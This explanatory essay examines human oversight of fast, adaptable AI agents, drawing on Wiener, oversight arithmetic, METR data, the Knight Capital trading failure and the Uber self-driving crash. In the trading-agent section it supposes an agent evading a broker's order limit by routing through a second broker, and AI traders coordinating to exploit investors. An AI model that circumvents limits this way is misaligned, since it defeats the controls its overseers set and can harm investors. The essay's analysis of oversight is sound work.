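# Handing control to AI that is as adaptable as people and much faster: the cognitive, ethical and legal concerns

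## Why adaptability and speed together are said to be a distinct problem

Human oversight of AI means putting people in a position to notice when an AI system goes wrong and to correct or stop it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes it a central safeguard for high-risk systems. Oversight is as old as automation, and its form has changed with the machines. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, start with steam-age machinery, which operators controlled directly through valves and switches. From the mid-twentieth century, engineers wrote a machine's logic in advance and operators monitored it as it ran. Liu and Xu argue that later systems, which learn from data, act faster than people can react and in ways people struggle to understand, making direct supervision impossible.

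AI agents are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves through software tools, often in many steps. The worry is that they combine human-level adaptability with machine speed, and some argue that this combination is a problem of its own. Human-level adaptability is the ability to handle new tasks and find unforeseen means to a goal about as well as a capable person. Machine speed means acting faster, or in greater volume, than a person can follow and check in real time.

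1. A fast but narrow machine can do only a limited range of things. Its designers can list them, work out which are dangerous and build in limits. A program that can only buy and sell shares needs a cap on its orders, and the 45 minutes of automated trading at the broker Knight Capital in 2012 are the usual warning about weak caps.
2. An adaptable but slow agent, such as a new employee, will do things that nobody listed. A supervisor can still watch the work, ask about it and step in before a mistake takes effect.
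3. A system that is both adaptable and fast defeats the list, because it can reach its goal by a route that its designers never considered.
4. It defeats the supervisor as well, because each action is over before anyone has understood it, or because there are too many actions to look at.
5. People who hand control to such a system therefore lose both of the ordinary ways of keeping it, and they lose them together.

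If this is right, the person whose job is to watch the system cannot take in enough to do it. People ordinarily blame someone who knew, or should have known, what was happening and could have acted otherwise, and an overseer who had no time to look meets neither condition. When a system causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame, philosophers call it a responsibility gap. In practice somebody often takes the blame anyway, and Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who answers for a system over which he or she had little control. The law has a related difficulty, because a statute can require an overseer and a company can appoint one without anybody being able to prevent harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, warns that badly designed oversight creates an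 illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility but lack the means to avert harm.

The steps do not fully support the conclusion. They show that neither a list of actions nor watching the agent is enough by itself. But designers can also limit what an agent can access, for example by withholding a password or a network connection, and this does not require them to foresee every clever route the agent might find. Much of the dispute is about whether such limits hold in practice against an agent that looks for ways around them.

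### Norbert Wiener's version

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised this worry at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959. In the printed version of his lecture, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people may act too slowly for their control of machines to be effective. For example, a car may hit a wall before the driver can notice the danger and brake.

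Wiener granted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but he argued that they may understand it only long after it has finished its task, too late to steer it. He thought of control as a loop in which a person acts, learns the effect and corrects. He compared a break in this loop to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients with healthy muscles cannot stand because they no longer sense their body's position. Operators whose machine works through its data faster than they can are in a similar state, because they have an off switch but do not know when to use it.

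Wiener rejected the popular view that a machine can put out only what somebody has put in. His evidence was the checkers programs of the day, which adjusted their strategy from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen. But the adaptability he described fell far short of a capable person's. The programs adapted only within a game with fixed rules, and they played the endgame clumsily. Wiener expected that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain remained better.

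Some of Wiener's examples involve no adaptability. The car has none, and neither does his bottle factory, which runs for maximum output until unsaleable stock bankrupts an owner who should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener's concern is the mismatch between two time scales, which can cause harm even over months, and he added that the same trouble arises whichever of the two controllers is faster. A difference in speed is therefore enough to produce the problem as he states it. Adaptability makes the problem harder to solve because people can't simply write down what the machine may do.

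Wiener advised that if nobody can interfere with a machine once it is running, people should make sure before starting it that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He explained why this is harder with a more intelligent machine by comparing it to slavery. A slave owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

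### Where a person can stand

Wiener's advice describes one of three positions people can take in overseeing an automated system. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop watches the system act and can intervene. In anticipatory oversight, people set the system's rules, its limits and the conditions under which it must call a person before it acts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose this as a complement to approving and watching, because they think both reach a structural limit with agents. Approving every action removes the autonomy that made the agent worth deploying. If people watch only the overall pattern, they notice some harms too late, because those harms become visible only when the pattern is complete.

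People who approve or monitor a machine's work also have psychological weaknesses that were known long before AI agents. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement, even against contrary evidence. It mainly affects people who approve the machine's work, because agreeing takes less effort than working the matter out again. People who monitor the machine are subject to the vigilance decrement, a decline in the ability to notice rare events during long monitoring. Gaube and colleagues describe people as poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and add that employers can make matters worse with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

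The framework by Gaube and colleagues also divides successful oversight into steps, which helps show where speed interferes. The overseer must receive the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly, then have the authority and skill to act and an intervention that is still available. Even an expert with full authority fails at the first step if the information arrives after the action, and at the last if the action cannot be undone. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents.

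### Speed, volume and the arithmetic of review

"Too fast to supervise" covers two situations. Sometimes a single decision is over before any person could react, as with Wiener's car, and extra staff would not help. In other cases a person would have time to check any one decision, but there are too many to check. For example, software may sort thousands of insurance claims a day, and an insurer that wanted more human checking could hire more people. Agents raise both problems, because they work in long chains of actions and operators run many chains at once.

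Suppose an agent takes 120 actions a minute and a careful check of one action takes 15 seconds. One reviewer can check 4 actions a minute, or 1 in 30. In general, n reviewers can check a share of 60n / (a × c) of the actions, where a is the number of actions a minute and c is the number of seconds per check. An operator who wants a person to check every action can use 30 reviewers, or keep one reviewer and cut each check to half a second.

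Employing thirty reviewers for one agent is expensive, and running it around the clock in three shifts takes ninety. But if each action would take a person a minute by hand, the agent does the work of 120 people, and using thirty reviewers still saves three quarters of the labor. If each action would take 15 seconds by hand, the agent saves nothing. A more serious problem is that the reviewers can work in parallel only if the actions do not depend on one another. If each step needs the result of the one before, the agent must wait 15 seconds for every approval, which limits it to 4 actions a minute however many reviewers there are. Each reviewer also sees only a thirtieth of the agent's actions, so all of them can miss harm that comes from a combination of steps that each look harmless.

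Cutting each human check to half a second preserves the AI's speed without adding staff. But that is only enough time to press a key, not to read a command, recall what it affects and think of a reason to refuse, so the approval shows little more than that a human was present.

Even the full 15 seconds per action may not be enough. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer checking 4 a minute will see one roughly every four hours, after hundreds of harmless ones, and vigilance declines in these conditions. An operator might instead review only 1 action in 30, chosen at random. There would then be a 71 per cent chance that none of ten harmful actions would be reviewed. Random checks give a fair estimate of how often the agent errs but seldom stop a particular error. Reviewing the riskiest actions works better, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as risky, which is already anticipatory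 oversight.

The figure of 120 actions is invented, but real workloads show a similar imbalance. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on how its own researchers use coding agents. According to a Russian news report on the data, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents put in 5.7 "agent workdays" a day for each researcher, which OpenAI defines as eight hours of continuous work each. That is about 46 hours of agent activity per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only following this work would have to take in nearly six hours of it every hour. By mid-October, more than a tenth of the researchers were running at least 16 agents at once.

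Volume alone does not make supervision impossible, though, and some of the literature does not clearly distinguish "impossible" from "not worth it". Baum and colleagues use the example of a "Secretary Agent" that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. At 15 seconds each, she could check four dozen messages in 12 minutes, although harder ones would take longer. She could check them all, but would lose much of the benefit of having the agent. Their argument against approving each action is therefore that it isn't worth the time. The distinction matters because someone who could have checked but preferred to save the time is more open to blame than someone who never had the chance.

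Managers might also object that none of this is new, since the head of a department of three hundred does not watch each act either. Baum and colleagues take the comparison seriously, as management theory since Peter Drucker has told managers to set goals and limits beforehand and judge the results afterwards. They answer that delegation among people depends on a shared understanding, which people build through training and professional life and which a manager can test by asking. An AI agent has not acquired this understanding in the same way, and talking to it is not guaranteed to change how it will behave. That is a fair reply, but it treats the missing understanding as the main problem and speed as something that makes it worse. An agent that misreads its instructions may finish the project before the next meeting, by which time a subordinate with the same misreading would have done only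 limited damage.

### How adaptable the systems of late 2026 are

This argument assumes that the systems are too adaptable to be covered by a list. The best-known relevant measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, runs the model on each task six times, fits a curve of success against human time and finds where it crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent takes. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so adaptability and speed do occur together, at least here.

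METR acknowledges that its measure has limits. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear success criteria that a computer can score. Since May 2026 METR has marked any value above 16 hours as unreliable on that set of tasks. Human completion times are also noisy. In March, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for the noise could lower the horizons of leading models by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out anything between zero and 60 per cent. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work.

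In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its main figure is available only second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

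Agents appear less capable in records of ordinary work than in tests. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), the source of the November data, found that in October agents completed on their own 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs down to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026)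 notes from the same report that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. Researchers at OpenAI also complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce material that needs close review.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes figures of this kind as proof that benchmarks mislead, because they favour tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. It also argues that the gap between benchmark and workplace is growing. The gap is already large, since agents manage tasks of about a working week on METR's benchmark but succeed just under half the time on tasks of two to four hours inside OpenAI. The two figures measure different things, though, because OpenAI's are estimates for whatever its researchers happened to delegate, while METR's tasks are self-contained and the same for every model. Naam's reading is the better guide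 to how much ordinary research an agent can take over today, but it is less useful for judging what an agent can do when set on one well-defined goal.

Faster AI development may also be closing the gap. METR examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful. Staff told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress.

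On this evidence, agents are not as adaptable as people across the board, and the argument is overstated when it assumes they are. A weaker premise is enough, because an agent can get around a list of permitted actions by finding one route that the designers did not account for. Software and cybersecurity, the fields METR mostly tests, offer many such routes. Uneven ability does not make supervision easier either. A reviewer who has seen an agent monitor training runs well has little reason to trust its serving code, where it fails three times in four, but automation bias is likely to lead the reviewer to trust it anyway.

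## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of automated trading in 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The software was fast but could not adapt, and it repeated one obsolete routine at an average of about 1,500 trades a second. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

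### From one missed server to 4 million trades

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if switched on.

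In July 2012 Knight added new code to the router so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would start only the new code. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

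Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 397 million shares, an average of almost 19,000 trades per order.

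Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display position limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares went into an account that also held positions from other sources, which made it hard to tell where they came from. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

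Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then ran Power Peg as well, so more customer orders set off the same runaway trading. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones.

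Knight's staff could have stopped the trading without checking all 1,500 trades a second, which nobody could have done. They could see that something was wrong, and 45 minutes was plenty of time to disconnect a router. They were in the position Wiener described, with an off switch but no rule for when to use it. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also noted that automatically comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have caught the problem.

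Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether it could block erroneous orders from any system. A cap on the firm's total exposure would have limited the losses in both cases, even if no one had foreseen the cause, so caps are as relevant to adaptable systems as limits on access.

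### Why a five-second pause stopped the Flash Crash

Two years earlier, automated trading had disrupted the market without any program malfunctioning. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traces the start of the fall to a large trader selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The trader's program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster.

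Meanwhile, trading in these contracts between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m. was ten times its average level, while the number of offers to buy fell notably, according to CFTC staff figures reported by the futures industry body FIA. At 2:45 the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The software looks for chains of "stop" orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, where each sale would push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

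CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, explained that during the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade. The price therefore could not fall further and no new stop orders took effect, while buyers had time to post new bids. When trading resumed, there were enough buyers to meet the sellers. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the CFTC figures also show that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal after the pause.

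Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling. The pause was long enough that day because the market was only briefly short of bids. No news had made the index worth much less, and many of the traders were automated and could send new bids within the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two regulators thought that the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might not be enough if a major news event moved prices.

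The pause also covered only one market, and individual shares kept trading. Some sold for a penny because dealers had left token bids at that price to meet a formal duty to quote. After the crash, CME proposed abolishing those bids.

### Who answers for an automated order

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, was already in force when Knight failed. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange and covers their customers' orders as well as their own. These brokers must have controls designed to block duplicate orders, orders with an erroneous price or size, and orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. Their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply.

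The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was under 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost, so it was probably a smaller deterrent than the loss. The firm was the only respondent. The SEC did not pursue the technician who missed the server, and faulted Knight for not requiring a second check. It also did not charge the chief executive, although he had signed a defective certificate. The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls actually complied, and the SEC accepted that he had not noticed the difference.

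This avoids a moral crumple zone, since the employee nearest the error is not blamed for a badly designed system. But it isn't strict liability, because the rule requires "reasonably designed" controls, and a broker that had them could suffer a large loss without breaking it. The fine also did not compensate investors who had traded at distorted prices.

US exchanges began phasing in market-wide price bands, called "limit up-limit down", in April 2013. For most large companies' shares, the bands prevent trades more than 5 per cent above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange halts trading in that share for five minutes. Exchanges run the bands and trading firms must comply with them, but trading can halt before anyone knows who caused the price to move. The bands would have prevented only part of the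 damage at Knight. The SEC attributed price moves of more than 5 per cent to Knight's trading in 75 of the 154 stocks, so the firm could probably have gone on building positions in many of the others.

Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires exchanges, clearing houses and certain large trading venues to test their systems, keep backups and report failures. Brokers such as Knight remain subject to the Market Access Rule instead. After the Knight case, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, to consider whether their controls and certificates met that rule.

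The European Union has gone further in requiring a way to stop automated trading. Since January 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, on every exchange it uses. The firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Its monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for these duties. Cancelling orders would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made, but a firm that must have this power has to decide in advance who may use it and when.

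### Which controls survive an adaptable trader

All of these controls rely on features that trading happens to have. Orders have a price and a size, and firms send them at a measurable rate, so engineers can set numerical limits before trading starts. A named firm also places each order on the exchange, so the regulator knows whom to hold responsible. Trading agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, call both conditions into question.

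Ordinary investors now use such agents. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes people who give an agent written instructions and let it trade through their broker. One customer's agent searches options trading data for large purchases, scores them, and buys when a trade meets his criteria. The US head of Moomoo, a trading platform that introduced the feature in April 2026, estimated that agents could carry out about 20 per cent of the platform's trading volume by the end of the year.

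Numerical limits still apply to these agents. A broker can cap the size of an order whether a person, a fixed program or an agent produced it, and an agent that tried to repeat Knight's 4 million trades would face the same cap. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends fixed filters outside the language model that check each order against a list of permitted investments, a maximum size and a ceiling on borrowing. It notes that it is hard to make these filters impossible to bypass without delaying orders too much. An adaptable agent can choose the trade and fast conventional software can place it, with the filter between them.

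*The Agentic ETF* (2026), a proposal for investment funds run by agents, acknowledges that a language model's failures are harder to list in advance than a fixed algorithm's, because the model can misread data, invent a reason for a trade or pursue a distorted goal. An exposure cap handles many of these failures for the same reason it would have helped Knight, but it does not catch a bad strategy made up of ordinary orders. *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, cites research in which AI models asked to design strategies tended to choose a few expensive, heavily publicised companies and did not beat a market index. Every purchase in such a portfolio could pass a check on price and size.

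The same is true of some kinds of manipulation. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research on how AI traders with good information could coordinate to exploit investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. They could do this without placing any single order that is too large, so a supervisor would have to look for a pattern across traders.

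An adaptable agent may also have more than one way to reach its goal. Suppose an investor gives an agent access to accounts at two brokers and tells it to buy a certain number of a company's shares. If the first broker blocks the purchase at its limit, the agent might complete it through the second, because each broker normally checks only the orders that pass through its own systems. Knight's router could not have done this. A limit on the investor's total position would prevent the second purchase, but only if somebody can see both accounts. If the agent can also transfer money or send messages, some of its actions have no price or size for a trading control to check.

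The second condition, that a named firm answers for each order, holds less well for agents that people build themselves. The Market Access Rule covers customers' trading, so the broker must still block runaway orders, but the rule does not require it to judge whether a customer's agent trades wisely. Realtid contrasts these agents with a Swedish service in which an algorithm also makes the investment decisions, but a licensed company must assess whether the service suits the customer and handle complaints. A saver who builds an agent gives up that protection and bears the consequences of the agent's decisions, and no Swedish authority supervises the agent.

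American regulators were still considering these questions in autumn 2026. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about agents whose trades are correlated, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) connects their concern with new AI trading tools at the broker Robinhood. The CFTC planned a forum for 28 October on autonomous trading agents and what oversight their transactions might need, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views, Law360 reported in *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

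Correlated trading is a harder problem for the law because firms that each stay within their limits can still cause a crash together. *The Agentic ETF* warns that agents using similar models and signals may crowd into the same trades, and *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) lists reliance on a few outside providers among regulators' concerns. If most traders ran similar agents, a five-second pause might bring in few new buyers, since the agents could all decide to sell again.

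The evidence that language models would behave this way is mixed. Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* summarises a European Central Bank paper by Anand, Kazinnik, Leonello and Panetti, who simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. Agents that learned only by trial and error tended to act together, and sometimes rushed to withdraw without good reason. Language-model agents did not panic needlessly, but they formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some withdrew and some stayed. Agents trading by the second may behave differently from these simulated fund investors. If the result carries over, some agents would still be willing to buy during a pause, but the regulator setting its length would find it harder to predict how many.

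## The driver as supervisor in the Uber and Tesla crashes

Uber employed people to watch its self-driving test cars in Tempe, Arizona, whereas nobody at Knight Capital had the job of watching the order router. Uber's drivers were humans on the loop, each sitting at the wheel of one car, whose job was to take over if the software failed. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

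### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software on a mapped route. The software predicted an object's path partly from its type. It predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was, and it did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of how the object had moved. It tracked Herzberg until the impact but never predicted that she would walk across the road.

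| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Changes to unknown object, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Changes to bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
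| 1.5 | Changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

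Uber chose the one-second delay because its engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over, without alerting the driver that the wait had begun. After the delay, it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded the alarm and slowed the car gently, so the driver was the only protection when the software responded too late to prevent a crash.

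The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's software disabled it whenever the software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided it or slowed sharply. In Volvo's simulation the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, when Vasquez was still looking down.

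### Where Vasquez was looking

A camera inside the car recorded her face. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time (nearly 11 of 31.5 minutes) looking towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

What she was looking at remains in dispute. She told the NTSB she had been using the tablet on which drivers logged events, but the tablet's records show no activity at that time. The NTSB concluded that she had been looking at her personal phone, on which her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while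 the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The phone was out of the camera's view. In all these accounts, she was not watching the road.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. A person could therefore have followed events, unlike Knight's 1,500 trades a second. The software was also not very adaptable, since it could not cope with a pedestrian in the wrong place. The crash is evidence about a narrower question in the argument, whether people can keep watching a machine that usually works.

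### Why people stop watching

The best-known experiments on this question began because wartime radar operators were missing submarines on long patrols. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth described them in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His subjects sat alone for two hours in front of a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour it jumped two steps, and the subject had to press a key. Subjects missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each of the next three. When they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the decline largely disappeared.

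Uber recommended a 20-minute break after two and a half hours and required one only after four and a half, far longer than it took Mackworth's subjects to get worse at spotting the signal. But Vasquez had been on public roads for only 39 minutes, and she had been looking down since before she reached them. Mackworth's subjects missed signals they were trying to see, so his vigilance decrement can explain why a diligent driver misses a hazard, but not why a driver reads or watches a phone.

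In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it varied. People who only had to monitor the gauges caught nearly all the failures.

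That last result may be weaker evidence against Vasquez than it seems. Monitoring was most of her job, but the failures in the simulator were frequent and the sessions short. Uber's fleet had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software in control. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so supervisors are likely to become less attentive as the software improves.

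Lisanne Bainbridge, also a psychologist, had described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the hardest ones, including taking over when the automation fails, often in unusual conditions. But operators who seldom run the process by hand lose the skill to do it and know little about what it has been doing recently. Better automation gives them less practice, so Bainbridge argued that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also noted that when a computer makes decisions too fast for the operator to check, the operator can judge only whether the overall result looks acceptable.

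*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how long drivers need to take back control. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual experiments ran from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and quicker if the warning was a sound or vibration or if they had been through a takeover before. Most of these studies used simulators, where people expect something to happen. Some drivers are also much slower than the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds when there was no emergency.

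Uber's alarm gave Vasquez 0.2 seconds. If it had sounded when the software recognised the emergency, she would have had 1.2 seconds, less than half the average. An alarm at the first detection would have helped more. By the NTSB's figures, a driver who braked within 3.5 seconds of that moment could have stopped in time. But at that point the software had classified Herzberg as a vehicle outside the car's path. If the car sounded an alarm for every such object, the driver would hear it constantly and soon learn to ignore it.

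### How the blame was divided

The prosecutor's office for the county that includes Tempe had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. Sheila Polk (2019), the neighbouring county's attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in her letter returning the case, but gave no reasons. She also warned that the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately, and asked for an expert to establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

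In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, NHPR reported, the prosecutor said Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was only a matter of time. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no civil jury decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

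The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing one. This is not a legal judgement, because the NTSB does not assign fault and federal law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages. The NTSB found that until autumn 2017 each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division, and supervisors rarely looked at the recordings of drivers. Even with so few checks, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in the eleven months to February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Uber therefore knew that its drivers' attention lapsed, and that its cars no longer carried a second person who might notice.

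### Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. She means more than a scapegoat, because the system's design puts the operator in that position. Her main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

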